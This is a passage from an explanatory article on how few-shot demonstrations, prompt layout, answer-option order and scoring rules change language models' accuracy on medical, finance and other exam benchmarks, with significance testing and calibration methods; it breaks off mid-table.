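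In a small comparison on four other medical tests, Nori and colleagues replaced the random demonstrations with ones that clinicians had chosen for an earlier project. GPT-4's accuracy changed by no more than one point on any test, which suggests that the advantage of clinician-chosen demonstrations may be slight. They didn't report this comparison for the licensing exam questions.

The gain also varied from one medical test to another, so GPT-4's gain of nearly three points on the Self-Assessment does not represent its gain on medical questions in general. GPT-4 gained between 2.4 and 4.2 points on four versions of MedQA, a collection of licensing questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. On six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, its average change was almost exactly zero. GPT-3.5's score dropped from 71.6% to 60.2% on PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research literature.

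The gains are uneven even within the licensing material. On Step 1, GPT-4 had its smallest gain in the Self-Assessment, 1.75 points, and its largest in the Sample Exam, 5.04 points. If demonstrations helped with some special feature of Step 1, the benefit should have appeared in both sets. The 5.04-point gain amounts to only six questions, so chance could easily account for much of the difference.

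### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between the models listed in C-Eval. In *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, Cui and Yao (2024) trained the open model Mixtral further on Chinese text to produce Chinese-Mixtral, then tuned that model on five million instructions. In *CFinBench*, Nie, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested eight more pairs of base and tuned models on a Chinese finance exam with 99,100 questions on subjects such as auditing, tax law and the certified public accountant qualification.

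CFinBench's figures are gains from three demonstrations. Its score gives 40% weight to questions with one right option, 40% to questions with several, and 20% to true-or-false questions, so it differs from ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. The table includes four of its eight pairs, along with GPT-4 on one part of the US licensing material.

| Model and exam | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
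| Chinese-Mixtral, C-Eval | 43.1 → 49.1 (+6.0) | 50.0 → 51.5 (+1.5) |
| Mixtral, C-Eval | 46.1 → 50.3 (+4.2) | 48.7 → 50.7 (+2.0) |
| Llama3-8B, CFinBench | 26.61 → 38.01 (+11.40) | 42.04 → 41.73 (−0.31) |
| Baichuan2-13B, CFinBench | 31.53 → 41.50 (+9.97) | 40.74 → 44.60 (+3.86) |
| Yi1.5-34B, CFinBench | 57.34 → 60.16 (+2.82) | 58.99 → 57.48 (−1.51) |
| Qwen1.5-32B, CFinBench | 55.15 → 57.64 (+2.49) | 59.87 → 58.80 (−1.07) |
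| GPT-4, Self-Assessment Step 2 | 90.62 → 91.50 (+0.88) | 84.75 → 89.50 (+4.75) |

All eight base models in CFinBench gained from demonstrations, by 4.2 points on average, while seven of the eight tuned versions scored lower with them. Demonstrations greatly narrowed the gap between the two versions of Llama3-8B. The tuned version leads by 15.4 points without demonstrations and by only 3.7 with three. Tuning and demonstrations seem to help this model in much the same way, perhaps because both indicate what kind of reply is expected. If tuning had mainly taught the model finance, the gap should have stayed wide when both versions got demonstrations.

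Chinese-Mixtral fits this account too. Its tuned version leads the base version by 6.9 points without demonstrations and 2.4 with five. On CMMLU, another Chinese exam suite with 67 subjects, Cui and Yao found that the lead shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0. But the tuned models still gained from demonstrations in these results, so instruction tuning doesn't necessarily make demonstrations harmful. Demonstrations had lowered Chinese-Alpaca-13B's C-Eval score by 4.2 points in 2023, but they raised the score of its successor, Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B, by 1.4.

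The GPT-4 pair shows the opposite pattern. Nori and colleagues had access to the base version, which gained less from demonstrations than the released version on all six parts of the licensing material and scored slightly lower with them on two. The base version led by 1.9 to 5.9 points under the zero-shot prompt, and demonstrations brought the released version to within two points of it on every part. The demonstrations may therefore have restored some performance lost in tuning. But the prompts for the released model were also modified to look like a conversation, so both the weights and the prompts differed.

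Of the 50 models in CFinBench, 42 scored higher with demonstrations and eight scored lower. Most are base versions, so the count is better evidence about base models than about chatbots. GPT-4, which is tuned, scored 55.80 without demonstrations and 54.69 with them. Nie and colleagues guess that the models that scored lower already understood the questions, and that the demonstrations didn't match how they were trained.

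Some of the largest gains in CFinBench probably occurred because the scoring program could find an answer in more of the replies. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, rose from 16.4 points zero-shot to about 25 few-shot. Random guessing would earn 10 points from the single-answer questions and 10 from the true-or-false questions, even with no credit for the rest. A zero-shot score below 20 therefore suggests that many replies contained no answer that the program could read.

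### Health exams in 2025 and 2026

More recent exam studies have found smaller changes. For *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) collected 12,751 questions from ten years of Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, biology and chemistry. They tested four instruction-tuned open models from 2023 and 2024 on the Spanish originals and on English machine translations. The models had to answer with the number of one option in a short fixed format. The few-shot prompt contained three demonstrations adapted from US medical licensing questions, although the discussion of the results refers to a single example.

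| Model | English accuracy | Spanish accuracy | English unanswered | Spanish unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.59 → 69.78 | 66.01 → 66.85 | 2.03 → 4.64 | 4.94 → 3.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.55 → 60.63 | 52.79 → 54.06 | 4.82 → 4.42 | 3.25 → 3.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.43 → 70.49 | 61.93 → 62.58 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.15 → 82.90 | 83.27 → 83.24 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

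The eight changes in accuracy range from −0.81 to +1.27 points and average about +0.35. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, barely changed. Correa-Guillén and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to the models' instruction tuning, and most of the CFinBench pairs are consistent with this explanation.

They also reported how often a model gave no valid answer, which helps show where the changes came from. In English, Mixtral lost 0.81 points and its share of unanswered questions more than doubled, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 72.1% to 73.2%. In Spanish, it gained 0.84 points because it left fewer questions unanswered, and its accuracy on answered questions stayed at about 69.5%. Both changes therefore seem to come largely from v, the share of readable replies. The calculation is approximate because the model may have left different questions unanswered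 under the two prompts.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, studied whether models decline to answer medical questions when they should. They also compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on MedQA and on AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Models had to answer with a single token naming an option. For each test question, the program chose demonstrations similar in meaning, which ought to help if models learn from relevant content. Machcha and colleagues describe the typical accuracy gain from few-shot prompting as modest on AMBOSS and marginal on MedQA. These descriptions summarize results across many models, and individual models may have changed more.

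For recent models that reply in the expected form, few-shot prompting raises scores on professional health exams by around a point or less in HEAD-QA v2 and by a small amount in the 2026 study. The gain can be much larger when a model does not otherwise reply in that form, which may explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise of 18.5 points in the Inspect Evals results. There is little evidence on the strongest models, and HEAD-QA v2 excluded closed models because of their cost.

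### Testing the difference

Small gains like these may be due to chance. An exam is a sample of the questions its writers could have set, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different gain.

Both prompts use the same questions, so the useful information is in the questions whose result changes. Suppose that demonstrations turn b wrong answers into right ones and c right answers into wrong ones, on an exam of n questions. The gain is (b − c)/n. To find its standard error, give each gained question a value of +1, each lost question −1 and every other question 0. The average of the squared values is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the square of the mean, (b − c)²/n², gives the variance for one question, and dividing by n gives the variance of the average. Its square root is

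SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n

A gain of more than about two standard errors would be unusual if the prompts were equally good over all possible questions.

McNemar's test uses the same counts and ignores the questions whose result didn't change. If neither prompt is better, each remaining question is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. For large counts, the test compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with a normal distribution. The exact version calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, and is safer when few questions changed.

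On the 376-question Sample Exam, GPT-4 got 317 questions right without demonstrations and 326 with five, a net gain of nine. Nori and colleagues didn't publish b and c, so the counts in this table are assumptions. The first and last rows are the extremes consistent with the two scores.

| Assumed gained and lost | Standard error, points | Gain in standard errors | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
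| 9 and 0 | 0.79 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| 15 and 6 | 1.21 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 29 and 20 | 1.86 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 59 and 50 | 2.77 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompts are equally good, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05. With 15 gains and 6 losses, the result is borderline, since the net gain is about two standard errors but the exact test gives 0.08. With 29 gains and 20 losses, nine more right answers would not be unusual if the prompts were equally good. The two published scores are therefore not enough to tell whether demonstrations helped on this exam.

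The larger exam, the 2,173-question Self-Assessment, is more informative. GPT-4 had a net gain of 63 questions on it. If results changed at the same rate as in the 29-and-20 case, about 173 questions were gained and 110 lost, and the net gain is 3.8 standard errors. With the least favourable counts that the scores allow, 353 gained and 290 lost, it is still 2.5 standard errors. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of questions, whatever the unpublished counts are.

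Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions usually overstates the uncertainty in their difference. On the Sample Exam, this method gives a standard error of 2.6 points, more than twice the paired standard error for 15 gains and 6 losses. Much of the variation cancels in a paired comparison because a question that is easy under one prompt tends to be easy under the other.

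In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 200 questions from each of six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, none of them a professional exam. For each test with a clear winner, they used an exact McNemar test to compare the best prompting method with the runner-up, and found no significant differences. The smallest p-value was 0.219, for accuracies of 71.5% and 69.5%. These accuracies differ by four questions, which gives this p-value only if the model got five questions right with the best method alone and one with the runner-up alone, so in this case a reader can recover the unpublished counts.

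The tests by Krazius and colleagues don't rule out an effect of demonstrations. On the arithmetic questions, accuracy was 54.5% without demonstrations and 62.5% with 100, a difference of 16 questions out of 200, but they didn't test that pair because neither method was among the best two. The difference would be about 2.5 standard errors if 40 answers had changed between right and wrong, and 1.8 if 80 had.

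### Clusters and the choice of demonstrations

The paired formula assumes that the change in score on one question is independent of the change on any other. This may not hold when several questions concern the same patient or passage, or when they share demonstrations, since a misleading set can lower accuracy on all of them. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster. If changes within clusters are positively correlated, the exam provides less independent evidence than its number of questions suggests, and the ordinary standard error is too small.

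Each C-Eval subject is a cluster with its own demonstrations, so the standard error of the average gain can be corrected for clustering by computing it from the subject gains. With K equally weighted subjects, it is s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of those gains. GPT-4 improved in 43 of the 52 subjects, stayed level in two and declined in seven. Its average gain is 2.36 points with a standard deviation of 2.5, which gives a standard error of 0.35. The average gain is nearly seven standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to depend on chance gains in a few subjects.

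The spread between subjects is not much larger than chance would produce. C-Eval averages 237 test questions per subject. If demonstrations changed the result on 15% of them, the standard error for one subject would be about 2.5 points, the same as the observed spread. GPT-4's gain of 7.7 points in art studies and its loss of 3.0 in high school mathematics therefore don't show that demonstrations help more in one subject than in the other.

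The choice of demonstrations adds a source of error that more questions can't remove. Let σ² be the variance of the change on one question, and τ² the variance of the true gain from one possible set of demonstrations to another. If an exam uses a single fixed set, the variance of its measured gain, as an estimate of what demonstrations do on average, is

σ²/n + τ²

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. Suppose τ is 2 points. An exam with one set then has a standard error of at least 2 points, however long it is. With 52 independent sets, one for each of 52 equally weighted subjects, the second term becomes τ²/52, which would alone give a standard error of about 0.3 points.

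This matters for the small gains in HEAD-QA v2, which uses the same three demonstrations for all its questions. If a tenth of the results changed, the paired standard error would be about 0.28 points, and Mistral's gain of 1.27 points in Spanish would be more than four standard errors from zero. But that standard error only covers uncertainty about the effect of this one prompt, and three different demonstrations might have produced a loss. Nori and colleagues drew new demonstrations for every question, which averages out much of the chance variation from the choice of demonstrations, so their Self-Assessment result is better evidence about demonstrations from that material in general.

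### Causes that the scores leave open

Even a significant gain doesn't show which part of the prompt is responsible, because the demonstrations' correct answers, added length, repeated option labels and examples of the required reply could each change the score. HEAD-QA v2 also presents the demonstrations to conversational models as earlier exchanges with a user, so the test question comes in the middle of a conversation instead of at its start, which could affect the score too.

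A model can also get the same score under both prompts while answering different questions correctly. If adding demonstrations turns 40 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong, those 80 changes are visible only in the results for each question.

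## Experiments that change the demonstrations

To find out what produces a five-shot gain, experimenters change one property of the demonstrations and keep the model, the test questions and the scoring rule the same. If five accounting questions with wrong answers help as much as five with right answers, the gain doesn't depend on the demonstrated answers being right.

The share of the gain that survives a change is

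share kept = (altered score − zero-shot score) / (ordinary few-shot score − zero-shot score)

A model that scores 50% with no demonstrations, 60% with ordinary ones and 58% with altered ones has kept 80% of its gain from demonstrations. This percentage means little when the gain is small. GPT-4 gained 2.36 points on C-Eval, so altered demonstrations that lowered its score by one point would seem to remove 42% of the gain. The best-known experiments use simpler tasks than professional exams, and demonstrations make a much larger difference on some of these tasks.

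### Random answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 datasets (16 classification and 10 multiple-choice). Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. They chose the models' answers by two methods, direct and channel. The direct method selects the answer that is most probable given the question, while the channel method selects the answer that makes the question most probable.

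Models nearly always score higher with correctly answered demonstrations than with none. Replacing the correct answers with random ones lowers scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

If the answers are random and each question has four options, about four of the 16 demonstrations will be correct by chance, and a model might learn from those. Min and colleagues therefore also tried demonstrations whose answers were all wrong. GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its improvement on the multiple-choice tasks. On classification its performance dropped by nearly 10%, but it remained better than with no demonstrations. Some datasets showed much larger effects than the averages. On one set of financial news sentences, random answers lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points.

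If the right answers contribute so little, something else in the demonstrations must be helping. To find out what, Min and colleagues removed other properties and tested GPT-J and MetaICL, a small model with extra training in using demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | What is missing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions with random permitted answers | Correct answers | 0 to 5 points lower than with right answers |
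| Random sentences from an outside source with random permitted answers | The kind of text used in the task | 3 to 16 points lower than with real questions, except for MetaICL under the direct method |
| Real questions with random English words as answers | The permitted answers | 5 to 16 points lower than with permitted answers under the direct method, 0 to 2 under the channel method |
| Questions alone, or answers alone | The pairing of a question with an answer | Close to the score with no demonstrations, or worse |

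Keeping the layout of the demonstrations was necessary but not always sufficient. When random sentences replaced the questions, MetaICL under the direct method kept 95% of its improvement from demonstrations on classification and 82% on multiple choice. GPT-J under the same method did worse on multiple choice than with no demonstrations, even though the layout and the permitted answers were still there. For an ordinary base model of that period, the questions helped even without their right answers.

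The Stanford AI Lab explains these results with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which the questions, answers and layout can each help a model infer the task even when questions and answers are paired at random. Min and colleagues conclude that the models were better at the tasks than their zero-shot scores showed.

They also point out that anyone with unanswered questions can attach random answers to them and use them as demonstrations, so a fair zero-shot baseline may be higher than the score from the bare prompt. For a law exam, the demonstrations would be five past questions with randomly chosen answer letters. Subtracting the score with these demonstrations from the ordinary five-shot score would give the part of the gain that depends on correct answers.

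### Reversed answers

A model may ignore random labels but still respond to labels that follow a consistent pattern. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by reversing the labels. In a film review task, every positive review in the demonstrations was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The test answers were not reversed, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%.

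When the labels in the demonstrations were reversed, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the reversed labels on most questions. Its average accuracy over the two-label tasks was 90.3% with correct demonstrations and 22.5% with reversed ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell to around 50% at worst.

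These results are consistent with those of Min and colleagues. With two labels, random assignment leaves about half the demonstrations correct, so they don't consistently support an alternative rule, whereas reversing the labels makes every demonstration support the same one. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was also the original GPT-3, which Lu and colleagues found could not adopt the reversed rule.

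In another test, Lu and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn their meaning only from the demonstrations. Large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, learned the meaningless labels better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But when the demonstrations reversed familiar labels, Flan-PaLM was more likely to keep to their ordinary meaning. PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance.

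*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports the same comparison for the open model families LLaMA and Falcon. When a model beat chance with correct labels, reversing the labels usually made it significantly worse. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversing labels substantially lowered classification accuracy. The claim that labels don't matter therefore holds at most for random labels and older models.

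### From film reviews to exam questions

Classification tasks resemble exams in that the model picks one of a few permitted answers, but a classification label means the same thing in every example. A model can therefore learn a rule for when a review is "negative" from 32 labelled reviews, the number that Lu and colleagues used for a two-label task. An exam letter such as C has no fixed meaning to learn, and five accounting questions with random letters don't suggest any other rule.

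The closest equivalent of reversal would be to shift the answer key by one place, so that each demonstration gives the letter after the right one. A model that applied the shift to the test questions would score far below 25%, but it could detect the shift only if it already knew the answers to the demonstrations. The test would therefore measure whether a model copies a rule about letters, not whether it had learned any accounting.

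The multiple-choice tasks that Min and colleagues used are closer to exams in content, since they include school science questions. However, their demonstrations gave each answer as the text of an option, such as "Bolts" or "Screws", rather than as a letter. Such demonstrations show what kind of answer is expected. In a lettered exam, the options already show this, so the demonstrations can add less.

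A model that scores well with corrupted prompts may still pay attention to meaning. Webson and colleagues found that people, like models, did the intended task when an irrelevant remark appeared between two sentences. People and models differed when the remark was a clear instruction to do something else. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, while GPT-4 still judged whether the second followed from the first. The experiment used no demonstrations, but it shows why random answers and consistently misleading ones need separate tests.

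### Frequent and recent answers

Demonstrations can also change how often a model gives each answer, regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-3 favours answers that appear often or near the end of the demonstrations. When the demonstrations were three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small GPT-3 model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. On a factual recall test with four demonstrations, the model repeated the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and the fourth's 16.1 points more often.

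Five demonstrations can't be balanced across four answer letters, because at least one letter must be the correct answer at least twice. If the correct answers fall on letters at random, 41% of such sets have the same letter three or more times. MMLU uses the same set for every question in a subject.

A third bias is GPT-3's tendency to predict words that are common in its training text. In a test where 14 topics appeared equally often, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias is also present with a zero-shot prompt, and demonstrations may raise a score partly by counteracting it.

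Zhao and colleagues turned their test with "N/A" in place of the question into a correction, contextual calibration, which needs no extra solved questions. Applied to the Alder question from the accounting example, with invented probabilities, it would work like this:

1. Keep the demonstrations, replace the test question and its options with "N/A", and record the probability of each letter.
2. Put the real question back and record the probabilities again.
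3. Divide each letter's second probability by its first.
4. Choose the letter with the highest result.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after "N/A" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability after the Alder question | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 0.60 |

Without the correction, the model chooses B, which is wrong. The question barely raised the probability of B, which was nearly as high when there was no question. It raised the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.35, and the correction changes the choice to C, which is right, without changing the model's knowledge of depreciation.

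Calibration can considerably change how much demonstrations improve accuracy. This table shows average accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3 before and after calibration, with the gain from demonstrations in brackets.

| Model and test | Demonstrations | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, 14 topics | 0 → 1 | 36.0 → 25.9 (−10.1) | 38.7 → 61.6 (+22.9) |
| 175 billion parameters, 14 topics | 0 → 1 | 22.0 → 79.3 (+57.3) | 59.7 → 85.3 (+25.6) |
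| 175 billion parameters, four news topics | 0 → 4 | 43.9 → 61.0 (+17.1) | 73.9 → 85.9 (+12.0) |
| 175 billion parameters, facts | 0 → 4 | 23.5 → 62.0 (+38.5) | 30.1 → 61.8 (+31.7) |

In the first row, calibration turns a loss into a gain, because the model repeats the single demonstration's topic less often. In the second row, calibration removes more than half of the gain, because it improves the zero-shot score far more than the one-shot score. Part of the demonstration's apparent benefit therefore came from reducing a bias that can be removed without a demonstration. On the facts test most of the gain remains after calibration, so bias doesn't explain all of the benefit.

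The method depends on an input that has no content. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for an empty string, "N/A", and a marker for a missing word. On the news topics, corrected zero-shot accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 66.5% depending on the input, compared with 48.5% uncorrected. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later versions, including one that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. It reports that both this version and the original can misjudge the bias when inputs have several sentences. An exam question with four options is such an input, so the correction would need testing on exams before anyone relied on it.

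### Order, number and choice

The order of the demonstrations can matter as much as their content because of the bias towards recent answers. In one prompt with two film reviews, Zhao and colleagues changed a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3% by putting the negative review last instead of the positive one. Five demonstrations can be arranged in 120 orders, and a standard MMLU run uses one of them. Adding demonstrations doesn't reliably help, since accuracy still varied widely between prompts with 16 of them. An evaluator can run several orders and report the spread in accuracy. The film reviews had only two labels, so the size of the effect may be quite different on an exam with lettered answers.

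The first few demonstrations usually help the most. The largest GPT-3 model scored 23.5% on the facts test with no demonstrations, 48.9% with one, 62.0% with four and 63.8% with eight. Min and colleagues also found a clear improvement with four demonstrations and little further improvement beyond eight, whether the demonstrations had correct or random answers. They suggest that a model needs only a few examples to pick up the kind of question, the permitted answers and the layout, but would need many more to learn which answer goes with which question.

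Krazius and colleagues found similar limits when they gave a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, hundreds of demonstrations for each of six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. Average accuracy was 74.5% with no demonstrations, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the model did best with no demonstrations, at 90.0%.

The choice of demonstrations may be more important than their number. Krazius and colleagues also searched a pool of solved questions for the five most similar to each test question and used those as demonstrations. With a pool of 300, average accuracy was 78.3%, slightly higher than with any fixed set. On elementary mathematics, accuracy was 66.0% with five retrieved questions, 58.5% with all 300 in the prompt, and 54.5% with none. This is consistent with relevant content helping, but they didn't try five random questions,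 so the advantage over 300 might come from the shorter prompt. They also found no clear difference between the best methods in significance tests.

There is less evidence on how the choice of demonstrations affects results on professional exams. Nori and colleagues saw little difference between clinician-chosen and random demonstrations, and HEAD-QA v2 used a single set. Neither study compared demonstrations from the exam's own subject with ones from another subject. That comparison would show whether five law questions help more on a law exam than five chemistry questions do. If both sets help equally, the gain can't depend on legal content.

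### Results on newer models

Demonstrations can lower the accuracy of an instruction-tuned model on MMLU. *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.4% with no demonstrations, 61.8% with one and 64.4% with two. Two demonstrations raised the same model's accuracy on other tasks, from 69.6% to 83.4% on a yes-or-no reading test and from 45.4% to 50.4% on film reviews with five possible ratings.

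The MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit a sample of 500 questions. In that case, the model lost a net 28 questions with one demonstration. That is about 3.2 standard errors if the result changed on 76 questions and 2.5 if it changed on 126, so chance in the selection of test questions is unlikely to explain the loss. The choice of demonstrations is a more serious concern, because Han and colleagues picked them at random once and then kept them fixed, and another set might have done less harm.

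Han and colleagues guess that the examples confused the model. The model may instead have copied the demonstration's answer letter, since its score fell sharply with one demonstration and partly recovered with a second, much as Zhao and colleagues saw in GPT-3. Counting how often the model chose that letter would help to settle this. Han and colleagues' method, which rescales the weight that the model's attention layers give to the first token of the prompt, raised both few-shot scores by 1.6 points, but they remained below the ordinary zero-shot score.

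The experiment used two demonstrations instead of the usual five, and its result doesn't show that MMLU demonstrations generally harm this model. On the health questions of HEAD-QA v2, three demonstrations barely changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. The effect evidently depends on the exam and the prompt as well as the model.

The changes are small for a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with zero and four demonstrations. The tasks were text classification, not exams. The table gives accuracy when the models answered without written reasoning.

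| Task | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 87.80 → 88.60 (+0.80) | 78.47 → 86.00 (+7.53) |
| Types of question | 93.00 → 93.60 (+0.60) | 80.16 → 77.20 (−2.96) |
| Film reviews | 94.53 → 95.99 (+1.46) | 92.11 → 93.81 (+1.70) |
| Irony in tweets | 85.37 → 86.73 (+1.36) | 49.13 → 61.73 (+12.60) |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 82.79 → 83.86 (+1.07) | 32.07 → 43.93 (+11.86) |

GPT-5.2 gained about one point on average and Qwen3-8B about six. GPT-5.2 had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference. Without demonstrations, it misjudged 17% of the tweets in the sarcasm test, and adding them reduced the number of errors by only about one-sixteenth.

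Qwen3-8B's largest gains also come from an unusual starting point. Its zero-shot accuracy on sarcasm was 32%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. A model can do that badly only by strongly favouring the wrong label, and demonstrations can correct this by showing how the people who labelled the tweets used the word "sarcastic". The zero-shot prompt already listed the permitted labels, so the model didn't need demonstrations to learn them. The answer letters in an exam have no such disputed meaning, so a 12-point gain on sarcasm is a poor guide to what demonstrations would do for tax law questions.

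### Which readings of the gain these experiments exclude

A five-shot gain alone is not evidence that a model learned the subject from the demonstrations' answers, because models up to the size of GPT-3 kept most of their improvement when the answers were random, and in some cases when every answer was wrong. But models sometimes use the content of the demonstrations as well as their form. Larger models followed reversed labels, and GPT-J lost its whole gain on multiple choice when unrelated sentences replaced the questions.

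The gain from demonstrations can also vary for the same model and test. Reordering two demonstrations or correcting for biased answers can change its size, and even turn a loss into a gain. A single five-shot score from one set of demonstrations does not show that variation.

Demonstrations could still help a model identify more correct options on an expert exam. Testing this would require three kinds of five-shot prompt on the same test questions: one with correct letters, one with random letters and one with demonstrations from another subject. Each would be run in several orders, with the letters balanced as far as possible. If the gain from demonstrations persisted with both random letters and a different subject, neither correct answers nor matching subject matter could be necessary for it. A lower score with random letters would be harder to interpret, because a capable model might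 recognise the wrong answers and continue the text as if its writer often made mistakes. That would lower the score even if correct answers had taught the model nothing.

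## Experiments that change the format and the scoring rule

An examiner can change a model's score without changing the questions, the demonstrations or the model. Changing the prompt format (the labels, separators, option order and instructions around the question) may lead the model to choose a different option. Changing the scoring rule affects only how the program converts the model's output into a score. Experiments on "prompt sensitivity" often mix these two effects, because a new format can also lead to replies that the old rule doesn't handle.

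### Separators, capitals and spacing

Even trivial changes of layout moved the scores of 2023 models by several points. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats. It varies the capitals in a field name, the mark that follows it, the spacing between fields and the style of the option labels. For the Alder question, three formats of this kind might be:

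```
A. £9,000   B. £10,800   C. £12,000   D. £20,000
Answer:

(A) £9,000 | (B) £10,800 | (C) £12,000 | (D) £20,000
ANSWER:

[I] £9,000 ; [II] £10,800 ; [III] £12,000 ; [IV] £20,000
Answer -
```

The study tested open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 53 tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification. Every prompt contained one or five demonstrations, written in the same format as the test question, and the demonstrations and their order stayed the same throughout. For each task, the study sampled ten formats and measured the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

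The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, instruction tuning and more demonstrations did not eliminate the spread.

A spread can't be negative, so random changes in the answers always contribute something to it. If any two of ten formats gave different results on 10% of 1,000 questions, with gains and losses equally likely, the spread across all ten would typically be about two points. The median spread of 7.5 points is well above that.

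The best format for one model was often not the best for another, so testing them all with the same format doesn't make a comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. When one led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

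These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and most of the tasks were not exams. They still help interpret five-shot gains from that period, many of which were smaller than 7.5 points.

### Option order and selection bias

Reordering the options alters a question more than changing a separator does, because it gives the right answer a different letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answer of every MMLU question to the same letter and tested models with no demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

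| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 on the original exam but three points above it when every correct answer is moved to A. The ranking changes because of selection bias, a tendency to prefer certain letters or positions regardless of content. This bias differs between models. Tuning can change the favoured letter without removing the bias, as a comparison of the two versions of Falcon-40B shows.

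The ordinary exam score shows little of this bias. LLaMA-30B's four scores average 53.4%, almost the same as its score on the original exam, because the right answers in MMLU are spread fairly evenly over the letters. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D, and use the standard deviation of those accuracies to measure the bias.

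Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), among others, had attributed the bias mainly to an option's position. Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effect of position from that of the letter. When they shuffled the labels, so that the options might run B, D, A, C, GPT-3.5's standard deviation on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the labels and asked for the text of the chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. Both results suggest that GPT-3.5's bias depended more on an option's letter than on its position.

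The second experiment also changed the kind of reply, so the missing labels may not explain the whole drop. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, still showed a clear bias without labels. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order didn't reduce its bias, and the standard deviation rose slightly to 6.1.

### Separating the letter from the option

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, which needs the model's probabilities but no answer key. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to two factors:

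P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter itself, and the belief is how likely it considers the option to be right. To separate them, the program rotates the options so that each one appears once under each letter. This invented example uses the Alder question:

| Options in order, A to D | A | B | C | D |
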